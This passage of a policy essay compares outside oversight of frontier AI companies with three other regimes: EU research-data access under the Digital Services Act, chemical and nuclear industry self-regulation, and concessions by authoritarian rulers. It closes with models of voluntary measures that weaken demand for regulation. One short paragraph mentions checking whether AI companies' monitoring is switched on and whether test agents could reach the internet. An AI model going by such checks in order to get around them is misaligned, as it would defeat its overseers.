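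In the EU, research access was no longer solely Meta's decision. The European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA in April 2024, partly because Meta was removing CrowdTangle without an adequate substitute for monitoring elections. That part of the case was still open in November 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*.

Article 40 of the act gives researchers a right to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the two routes to the data.

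Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply to platforms for public data, such as posts anyone can see. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, a route that opened fully only in October 2025. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, makes the decision. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* sets out the steps. If the Irish regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform can ask for amendments, which may lead to mediation, or challenge the request under Irish law. The regulator can withdraw access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions.

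### What happens when a platform refuses

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules and impose periodic payments until it complies, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. It issued its first such fine in December 2025, ordering X (formerly Twitter) to pay €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data.

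X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. It rejected applicants who could not prove that the data would be useful only for studying systemic risks. The Commission replied that researchers need not prove this. It also treated taking more than two months to process a request as undue delay, and found that eligible researchers may use automated tools to collect public data without asking the platform first.

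Researchers can also go to court. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes a case brought by Democracy Reporting International, which wanted to study risks around the Hungarian elections. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group access to public data, without quota limits, until the end of June. The court confirmed that researchers have a personal right to the data and can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. German courts usually expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two, which is difficult when a platform keeps replying with more questions.

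X then had to change its procedures. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will provide public data free of charge, process applications faster and stop banning eligible researchers from collecting data automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reported that a board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, although the Commission then clarified several points. Samuel (2026) worried in *X's Data Access Remedies* that X mainly wanted to avoid daily penalties. A tracker of researchers' applications had not recorded any case of X granting direct access.

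The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and X has until early 2027 to implement its plan. Meta's case has moved even more slowly. In October 2025 the Commission announced that TikTok and Meta appeared to be denying researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Burdensome procedures often left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. By late July 2026 the Commission had not fined Meta under the Digital Services Act. The commitments it made binding on Meta that November concern users' reports and appeals, not researchers' access (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

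The route to non-public data has been slower still. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who reported that regulators had not yet approved any applications. They question applicants over several rounds, demand detailed data protection plans, and require a separate application for each platform. Some of this caution is sensible after Cambridge Analytica, but the route had produced no data nearly a year after it opened.

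### The voluntary and the legal version compared

| Question | The 2020 election study | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Meta and the academics together, with Meta better informed about what was possible. | Researchers, if their question concerns systemic risks in the EU. |
| Who controls access? | Meta, whose staff handled the raw data. | The platform at first for public data, subject to the Commission and the courts. A regulator for non-public data. |
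| Who decides on publication? | The academic lead authors, after Meta's privacy and legal checks. | The researchers. Those who receive non-public data must commit to publishing their results. |
| What must follow a bad finding? | Nothing. | Nothing automatically, but the Commission can use the finding as evidence in a case. |
| Who can change or end it? | Meta could decline any further study. | EU legislators can change the right. Regulators can end one researcher's access. |

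The public has so far learned more from the voluntary study than from Article 40. Meta altered the feeds of thousands of people at the academics' request. Article 40 entitles researchers to data, but it does not oblige a platform to run an experiment for them, and it would be of little use for studying an American election.

Legally required access takes more control away from the company. X's refusals led to a fine and a court case, while Meta could close CrowdTangle to American researchers without breaking any comparable law. Research can also have consequences under the act. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) found that the Commission had relied on evidence from civil society groups to prove X's breaches. But it also found that the Commission had refused to release its decision against X, partly because publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. A committee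 of the US House of Representatives published the document first. The Commission can fine companies, but it still worried about keeping their goodwill, much as METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

The EU has recently extended this regime to one AI product, ChatGPT. Bruns notes that the EU designated it as a very large search engine because the act has no category for AI systems. Researchers can now request data on ChatGPT's systemic risks without an invitation from OpenAI. The designation covers a service that the public already uses, so it does not give researchers a right to examine OpenAI's unreleased models.

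## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

American chemical companies and nuclear operators have run voluntary safety programmes alongside government regulation for decades. Each industry set up its programme after a disaster. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began without outside inspections or effective penalties. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every American nuclear plant, and a federal agency can shut down a reactor if its operator ignores serious problems.

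### The codes of Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It hurt the reputation of every American chemical company, because most people did not distinguish between them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study by King and Lenox (2000), reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

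The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

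Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

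Supporters thought that executives would shame poor performers and share good techniques when they met. Sceptics expected dirty companies to join for the reputation and do very little. Membership could even hide poor performance, since outsiders would be unable to tell careful companies from careless ones.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox could test these predictions because US law has required factories to report their toxic emissions publicly since 1987. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest were the comparison group.

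King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the reports cover both methanol and phosgene, a chemical weapon, and adding up the pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on how much of each chemical a company may spill before it has to notify the authorities. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They counted a company as improving if the average score of its plants got better from one year to the next.

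The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. Without the comparison group, the association could easily have credited the programme with the whole decline.

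One weakness of the study is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger added in their draft *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the more cautious analysis relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production data. They also worried that companies might have joined because they found pollution especially hard to reduce.

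To solve this, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant in question. For example, if New Jersey officials force a company to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its Louisiana plant is not directly affected by the pressure. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to several years of lost progress.

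The same two economists found much better results on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different method gave a much smaller benefit, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have worked better on accidents because an explosion costs the company a lot of money and makes the news, while routine emissions usually do neither.

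### What outside certification changed

The association began offering voluntary peer reviews in 1996 and announced mandatory third-party certification in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes a scheme in which accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The scheme started in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

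King was hopeful about such changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Later studies give that claim little support. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification became compulsory and found that it had no discernible effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

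One likely reason is that the auditors certify management systems. They check that a company has a procedure for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but they do not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. There may also have been less left to gain, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, compared with 13% in 1988. If the industry had hoped to forestall regulation, it did not succeed for long.

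### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, President Carter said the industry should set safety standards and monitor compliance with them. The companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. INPO's leaders told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that they would rather speak of "benchmarks of excellence" than standards. INPO's leaders wanted operators to do better than the legal minimum.

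INPO's inspection teams include employees of other nuclear plants, who can spot problems that local staff have stopped noticing and take good ideas back to their own plants. The teams watch operators, maintenance crews and supervisors at work, then present their findings to the company's chief executive and rate the plant. They return sooner if the plant's performance worries them.

INPO keeps these ratings from the public, but the company's managers and its insurer can see them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures nuclear plants, has made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance. An operator with a poor report therefore has to worry about how its insurer will respond.

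The best-known account of the programme is *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement after it, and he gives INPO much of the credit. The operators were "hostages" because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. According to King and Lenox, Rees also emphasized the small number of companies, the regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

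### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

INPO prefers to work privately with operators. King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO had shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, one of which ended in a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania station run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, the NRC ordered the shutdown first, and INPO then used the regulator's attention to press for deeper changes. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. A senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

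INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at the station in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it the lowest of five ratings. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent another team. Senior NRC officials also expressed concern. In late 1986 the station's rating rose by one grade.

Around the same time, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control room more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers, but this changed nothing, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the station down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had warned of poor standards and weak supervision for more than two years, but the reactors had kept running.

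The company blamed the operators. INPO thought the main problem was at headquarters, where managers had ignored or played down bad news for years. In December the company refused to show INPO the material from its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted. The interviews included reports that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

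In his letter, Pate told the board that operators had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held responsible. He wrote that moving the same managers into new positions would not be enough, and asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the station's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC eighteen days later. He said the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that management was responsible and said the company was looking for an outsider to lead the reorganisation of its nuclear business. The company had already hired 29 people from outside, so the changes were not all due to the letter.

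INPO saw the problem early and understood it better than the company did, but its private criticism alone did not make the company fix it. After the NRC closed the station, the company needed permission to restart and could no longer treat INPO's advice as one opinion among many.

Lochbaum (2008) argued from later failures that INPO's enforcement was inadequate. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that breaks the NRC's rules must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO could make operators improve in time, plants such as Davis-Besse in Ohio and D. C. Cook in Michigan would not have had to close for more than a year. Lochbaum also accepted that the NRC shared the blame for a near miss at Davis-Besse, so having a regulator as a backup does not guarantee safety.

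### Why the more secretive programme seems stronger

Members of the American Chemistry Council now have to post environmental information on its website, while INPO keeps its ratings confidential. Yet INPO appears to constrain its members more. This is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution, because all the nuclear operators joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison, and outsiders cannot check its private ratings against later performance. Rees had to rely largely on interviews, whereas King and Lenox had emissions data that the law required companies to publish.

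If INPO is stronger, that is partly because of who receives its findings. People who read about a chemical company's emissions can complain, but an insurer can reconsider a policy, a board can replace managers, and the NRC can close a plant. Keeping the findings private may also make staff more willing to admit mistakes to inspectors.

The small number of operators probably helps too. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted only 26 utilities running reactors at 66 American sites. In such a small group, it is harder for one company's problems to go unnoticed. But the other operators' representatives knew about Peach Bottom's problems and still could not persuade its managers to act.

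Shared reputation is a weaker explanation because the chemical industry had that problem too, though it may have mattered more to nuclear operators. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill observed that neither the public nor the government would let hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation continue if they had many accidents. Chemical companies had less reason to fear an industry-wide shutdown. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can also protect its reputation through better publicity, without making its members' plants cleaner.

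The NRC's power over licences explains why ignoring INPO's warnings could become expensive. Offshore oil is some further evidence that regulation matters, because many of the same companies work under different regulatory systems. The commission found that between 2004 and 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate of those in European waters. The American regulator had often adopted standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative said these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The commission blamed differences in both culture and regulation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a strong regulator. But it suggests that the same company can behave quite differently depending on who oversees it.

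King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. The disappointing results of certification are consistent with that view, since the chemical industry brought in outsiders but gave them little power. However, the auditors also did not measure emissions, which may explain the results too. Two programmes are too few to separate these causes, and nobody has shown that INPO would work without the NRC. When the oil spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman William Reilly told Claims Journal (2010) that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

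The NRC may be getting weaker. An executive order of May 2025 requires it to make major revisions to its rules by the end of 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a February roundtable whose participants were concerned about threats to the agency's independence and suggested that INPO could speak up for it. INPO has a practical reason to do so, because operators could more easily ignore its private warnings if they no longer feared the NRC.

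The five questions show how differently the two programmes distribute control.

| Question | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The trade association writes the codes. Each company sets its own targets. | INPO, which examines both the plant and its corporate management. |
| Who controls access? | The company, which at first assessed itself. Since 2005 it has had to admit auditors. | INPO inspects every plant, but a company may resist requests for internal records. |
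| Who decides on publication? | The association, which now requires members to disclose some environmental data. The law separately requires emissions reports. | INPO keeps ratings private but can share findings with the insurer, and has sometimes involved the NRC. |
| What must follow a bad finding? | Advice and pressure from peers. The association had never used its power to expel a member. | More visits and appeals to the board. The NRC can order a shutdown under its own powers. |
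| Who can change or end it? | The association can rewrite the codes, and a company can leave. | The industry can change INPO, but a company that left would risk its insurance and would still answer to the NRC. |

### How far the comparison applies to AI companies

Frontier AI companies resemble nuclear operators in that there are only a few of them and a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all. But Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed advantages the nuclear industry had that others may lack: a single accident that transformed the whole industry, little competition, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets for operators to protect from one another.

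AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their training methods, so an INPO-style inspection of Anthropic by a team that included OpenAI engineers would alarm both companies. Antitrust law could be another obstacle. Scientific American's *Safety First* noted that oil companies might need an exemption before they could inspect one another this way.

AI evaluators also have less settled ideas of what safe operation looks like. Nuclear inspectors know how a control room should work and can easily recognize that operators sleeping on duty is a violation. King and Lenox could measure phosgene in pounds. By contrast, Anthropic says its tests often cannot establish whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A regulator with the NRC's powers would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to stop a release.

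Some AI safety practices are easier to check. Inspectors could find out whether a company had completed its promised tests, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether agents in a supposedly isolated test could reach the internet. These checks do not require agreement on how to measure a model's most dangerous abilities.

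## Elections and parliaments in authoritarian states

Authoritarian rulers answer to no body like the agency that can close nuclear plants in the United States, yet nearly all of them hold elections or keep a parliament. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) cites a count in which only six of 172 countries with more than half a million people held no direct national election between 2000 and 2008. Political scientists have long studied why rulers open these institutions and how they keep power afterwards. Their research compares dozens of countries over decades, while embedded evaluation at AI companies is only a few months old.

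An important difference is that AI companies operate under law, and a legislature can regulate them without their permission, while people in a dictatorship usually have no independent court that could hold the ruler to a promise. AI companies also cannot jail their critics, and their employees and customters can leave. The two are similar only in that both companies and rulers let outsiders in on terms they mostly wrote themselves, perhaps hoping to avoid a larger loss of control.

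### Elections that are real but unfair

Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, followed all 35 regimes that were, or became, competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995. They use the term for civilian governments that hold meaningful elections but abuse the state so heavily that the opposition cannot compete fairly. Opposition parties can campaign openly and sometimes win. A fully authoritarian country may hold no national elections, as in China, or hold elections whose result nobody doubts, as in Egypt after the Cold War.

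Much of the incumbents' advantage came from money, broadcasting and the courts, so an observer who watched only the polling stations would have missed most of it. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, admitted spending 13 times as much as its two main opponents combined in the 1994 election, although the voting was technically clean. In Peru, private television stations took up to $1.5 million a month from the state intelligence service to limit their coverage of the opposition. Malaysia's prime minister had packed the judiciary, which allowed him to imprison his main rival on dubious charges.

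Many rulers introduced elections under foreign pressure. The end of the Cold War cut off the money the superpowers had given to friendly dictators, and in 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced they would link aid to democracy and human rights. But Western governments mainly looked for multiparty elections and paid much less attention to the press and the courts. Rulers learned that a passable election was often enough to deflect demands for further change. Foreign officials who wanted democracy accepted elections instead, much as officials who want AI companies to be accountable might accept voluntary transparency.

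Elections also put these rulers at risk. When the opposition seemed about to win, an incumbent had to either let it win or openly steal the election, which could bring isolation abroad and conflict at home. By 2008, 15 of the 35 regimes had become democracies. In ten others, the ruler fell at least once, but the successors also governed undemocratically. In the remaining ten, the ruler or a chosen successor stayed in power. The outcomes differed sharply by region.

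| Region | Regimes | Became democracies | Changed rulers without democratising | Kept the same rulers or their successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Former Soviet Union | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Asia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Levitsky and Way explain most of this pattern by the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union through trade, diplomacy, travel and the flow of information. In countries with dense ties, abuses soon became known abroad, and many people at home stood to lose if the country became isolated. No authoritarian government in these countries stayed in power through 2008. Guyana, Macedonia and Romania democratised despite unfavourable domestic conditions.

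Where ties were weak, the outcome depended more on how well organised the state and the ruling party were. Strong organisations helped the rulers of Malaysia and Zimbabwe survive serious challenges. Rulers with weaker organisations often fell, especially if their countries were vulnerable to Western pressure. Their successors were usually authoritarian too, as in Georgia and Zambia.

Benin, Ghana and Ukraine all democratised although the theory predicted they would not, and the count stops in 2008. All 35 regimes held elections, so comparing them cannot show whether a country that opens its institutions is more likely to democratise than one that does not. The comparison does show that elections alone were not enough to produce democracy. Malaysia and Mexico each held them for five decades without becoming democracies, although Mexico later became one. If AI companies are at all similar,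 evaluators could work inside them for years without reducing the companies' control, and any change would depend largely on pressure from elsewhere.

### How to tell whether a concession shares power

A parliament can constrain a ruler, or it can just give his rivals comfortable positions. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) proposes a test to distinguish the two. To count as sharing power, a ruler must give the other side some benefits, such as money or influence over policy. He must also reallocate power so that taking those benefits back would harm him.

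Saudi Arabia passes only the first half of the test. Citizens get lucrative public-sector jobs in return for not organising politically. The jobs are valuable, but holding one gives a citizen no way to stop the government from abolishing it. Meng and colleagues call this a pure spoils transfer.

England after the revolution of 1688 passes both halves of the test. Parliament approved budgets for one year at a time, and an expired budget did not renew automatically. Parliament also met regularly and controlled military funding. A king who stopped cooperating with it would soon have struggled to pay for his government and his army. Members of Parliament did not have to trust his intentions, because breaking the arrangement would have hurt him.

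A promise can also fail the test because the institutions behind it are weak. After Sudan's regime changed in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months. The generals could break this promise with few consequences, so it was hard to believe. Meng and colleagues describe the problem as a Catch-22, since a ruler who wants to share power through institutions needs strong institutions to make the offer credible.

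An outside court can impose the missing penalty. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party kept control of state governments across the American South through voter suppression and coercion. Meng and colleagues class these states as authoritarian regimes within a larger country. But the states were subject to the US Supreme Court, which in 1944 struck down primary elections reserved for white voters, and the consequences of disobeying it would have been prohibitive.

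An AI company is also subject to courts, so unlike Sudan's generals, it can sign an enforceable contract that guarantees an evaluator's access for a fixed period and sets a penalty for ending it early. Weak institutions therefore do not explain why companies so often keep the power to change or withdraw their commitments.

By this test, METR's position at Anthropic is somewhere between a Saudi public job and a seat in the English Parliament. Ending the access would probably embarrass Anthropic somewhat, but the announced terms give METR no other way to punish it. The legal right to research data in Europe has stronger backing because the European Commission can fine companies that violate it, as it did with X.

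Rulers seldom accept such constraints without a threat. In the models that Meng and colleagues review, a ruler shares power only if his challengers can credibly punish a refusal, for instance by revolting, if sharing would persuade them not to, and if he prefers giving up some power to facing the punishment. When challengers are weak, he does better by keeping all his power. By the same logic, a company may be most willing to give evaluators real power when legislation seems close.

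### Publicity for delegates in Vietnam

Vietnam is a single-party state with less open elections than those Levitsky and Way studied, though candidates outnumber seats and some delegates to the National Assembly lose. Twice a year, the delegates question ministers for two days. Some questions are sharp, and a transport minister once resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. But about 70% of delegates do not speak in these sessions.

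Aid donors had been paying for projects to publicise the work of legislatures in authoritarian countries, hoping that journalists and campaign groups would push legislators to do better even where voters had little influence. Malesky and colleagues thought publicity might make legislators perform worse. Criticism in parliament helps rulers learn about discontent while keeping the argument contained. But if the public is following closely, it can also embarrass the leadership, so a prudent delegate will say less.

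To test this, they worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, which created web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates and left another 318 without pages as a control group. From January to May 2010, the newspaper introduced two delegates a day, with photographs and background articles. When the assembly met, it added transcripts and a daily scorecard showing how many speeches and questions each delegate had contributed, how many questions criticised the government or concerned the delegate's own constituents, and how this compared with other delegates. The newspaper also delivered a letter to each of the 144, telling them that a large audience was following their page.

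The assembly already published its transcripts, but in files of two hundred pages or more, and the researchers and several assistants had needed over a month to work out what each delegate had said. In Fox's terms, the experiment replaced fairly opaque transparency with clear transparency.

On average, the pages had no measurable effect on how delegates behaved. As many spoke more as spoke less. The researchers then compared provinces by the share of people with internet subscriptions, since a page matters more where constituents can read it. At about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two major cities, delegates with pages asked significantly fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% below that of the control group.

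Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Officials were less likely to renominate these delegates, or placed them in districts that were harder to win, and voters do not seem to have been responsible for the difference.

In *Sunshine works*, Anderson (2013) argues that the same results point to a positive effect overall. More than 80% of delegates worked in conditions where the estimates predict that publicity would help, although not by a statistically significant amount. He adds that critical speech was more common where more people had internet access, and that the two groups of delegates already differed before the experiment. Malesky and colleagues had reported some differences themselves, such as the average vote share in 2007, which was 71% for delegates with pages and 73.5% for the control group. They say their conclusions held when they allowed for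 this.

Anderson's point about the 80% is strong. The average subscription rate in the delegates' provinces was below 1.5%, so the evidence that publicity silenced people comes from a few unusual places. Malesky and colleagues call those findings more speculative. But even on Anderson's reading, publicity did not significantly improve the performance of most delegates.

Similar publicity may work better where voters have more power. Malesky and colleagues cite a pilot study in Uganda, which has held several competitive elections. Members of parliament who received scorecards there were 50% more likely to participate in later sessions. Ugandan voters could reward an active member, while a Vietnamese delegate depended more on party officials. Two experiments in such different countries cannot prove that this difference explains the results, but the explanation fits what happened at the 2011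 election.

AI company employees who talk to evaluators are in a somewhat similar position to the Vietnamese delegates. Readers of the published report may value their candour, but the company decides whether they keep their jobs, subject to any legal protection they have.

The question sessions take little control away from the party. Delegates choose what to ask, but party-controlled election boards organise the candidates. The assembly releases transcripts, but officials tell journalists every week which stories they cannot cover. A minister who answers badly may be embarrassed and, very rarely, lose the post. Party leaders can punish a delegate whose criticism goes too far, and no independent body could stop them from narrowing the sessions.

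### Whether concessions keep rulers in power

In survey data from 31 non-democracies, the degree of political liberalisation had no clearly positive effect on support for the regime. One might expect such an effect if a limited opening reduced the demand for a larger one. The comparison is imperfect, because people under harsh governments may be afraid to criticise them, which would make the most closed regimes look more popular than they are. A ruler may also open a parliament to win over a few dangerous rivals, which could work without changing public opinion.

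*Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) argues that concessions can protect a ruler at first and weaken him later. In the paper's model, a ruler either allows a free election or represses the opposition while granting it some legislative seats. The opposition can accept the seats or revolt.

Suppose the opposition would win 60% of the seats in a free election, but a revolt would be as bad for it as losing 40% of the seats. Revolting is then worth 20% of the seats to the opposition, so the ruler can prevent a revolt by granting it that share. He keeps 80%, but the repression he needs is as bad for him as losing 30%. That leaves him with the equivalent of 50%, more than the 40% he would get from a free election, so the dictatorship continues.

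The opposition then uses its seats to organise, which reduces its losses from a revolt to 20%. The ruler now has to grant it 40% of the seats to prevent one. He keeps 60% but loses 30% to repression, which leaves him with 30%. A free election is still worth 40% to him, so he allows it. In general, if *s* is the opposition's share in a free election, *m* its loss from a revolt and *r* the ruler's loss from repression, he must offer *s* − *m* to prevent a revolt. Continuing the dictatorship is worth 1 − (*s* − *m*) − *r* to him and a free election is worth 1 − *s*, so he prefers the election once *r* is greater than *m*. He can foresee this and still make the first concession, because otherwise he would face an immediate revolt.

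Skigin and Pérez-Liñán tested the argument on dictatorships in 20 Latin American countries between 1945 and 2010. They counted the parties in each legislature with a standard measure that gives large parties more weight. Each additional party by this measure nearly tripled the odds that people inside the regime would lead a transition to democracy. Additional parties did not make another dictatorship more likely to replace the regime. They probably would have if a large number of parties were just a sign of general instability.

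A ruler who already plans to democratise may allow more parties, so causation could run the other way. To address this, the study used electoral rules from before 1945, which influenced the number of parties decades later but could not have been a response to post-war politics. The effect remained under two of three ways of classifying regimes and was not statistically significant under the third.

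Mexico went through the whole sequence. In 1963, amid growing social conflict, the PRI set aside seats for minority parties, and its share of the lower house fell from 97% to 83%. A reform in 1978 lowered that share by about ten more points. These concessions discouraged violent protest and divided the PRI's opponents. But the opposition grew, and the PRI rigged the 1988 election. To regain legitimacy, it accepted an autonomous electoral institute and later gave opposition parties more access to the media. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

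In 1979, Brazil's military rulers allowed new parties in order to split the opposition. The number of opposition parties rose as intended, but the government lost its majority in the lower house in 1982 and the presidency in 1985.

Small concessions seem to have been safe for rulers. The risk of democratisation stayed low while the ruling party kept tight control of the legislature, and rose noticeably when the legislature had around two parties by the weighted measure. Earlier research had found that having a legislature helps a dictatorship survive. However, the evidence comes from Latin America, and five of the six regimes that Levitsky and Way followed in the Americas became democracies. The same concessions might have weakened rulers less in the former Soviet Union, where only one of six regimes became a democracy.

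If the argument held for AI companies, each grant of access would make evaluators better informed and better staffed, and so better able to ask for more. That is plausible, but evaluators gain less from access than opposition parties gained from seats, because evaluators have no vote on a company's decisions. After a reform in 1993, the PRI needed opposition votes to amend the constitution, so its opponents could bargain. Even with that advantage, Mexico's opposition took 37 years to get from the first reserved seats to the presidency.

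## Experiments on whether voluntary measures weaken demand for regulation

Companies may volunteer modest safeguards to forestall a much costlier rule, just as Mexico's ruling party reserved seats for its opponents at a time of growing unrest. Researchers can test part of this mechanism by describing a voluntary measure to people and seeing whether they still want a law.

### How a company can forestall a rule

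Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated politics as a market that consumers can choose to enter. To enter, they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, which they will do only if the rule they might win is worth more than the effort. A company can therefore discourage them by voluntarily cutting some of its pollution. Even if consumers want further cuts, they won't campaign for a rule if what they could still gain from it is worth less than the effort.

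Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced their releases when the threat was greater. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies restrain themselves when they feel threatened, but it does not show that their restraint then prevented a law. Places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, and a company could be responding to them.

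Suppose a binding safety rule has a 60% chance of passing, and would cost a company 100 and benefit the public by 100. The company's expected cost and the public's expected benefit are then both 60. The company could also adopt a voluntary measure that costs it 5 and is worth 20 to the public until a rule replaces it.

If the measure cuts the chance of a rule to 30%, the company pays 5 for the measure and expects to pay 30 for the rule, or 35 in total. The public has a 30% chance of getting 100 and a 70% chance of getting 20, for an expected benefit of 44. The company saves 25 and the public loses 16, even though the measure itself does some good. If the measure cuts the chance only to 52%, both are slightly better off than without the measure.

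| Illustrative case | Chance of a rule | Company's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary measure | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| The measure greatly weakens demand for a rule | 30% | 35 | 44 |
| The measure slightly weakens demand | 52% | 57 | 61.6 |
| The measure strengthens demand | 65% | 70 | 72 |

With these numbers, the company gains if the chance of a rule falls below 55%, and the public gains if it stays above 50%, so both gain only when it is between 50% and 55%. The last row shows the outcome that defenders of voluntary transparency hope for. A company that foresaw this outcome would volunteer only if it had a motive other than reducing its own costs.

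Whether the public ends up worse off also depends on how good the measure is. If the chance of a rule falls to 30%, the measure would have to be worth about 43 to the public, rather than 20, to make up for the loss.

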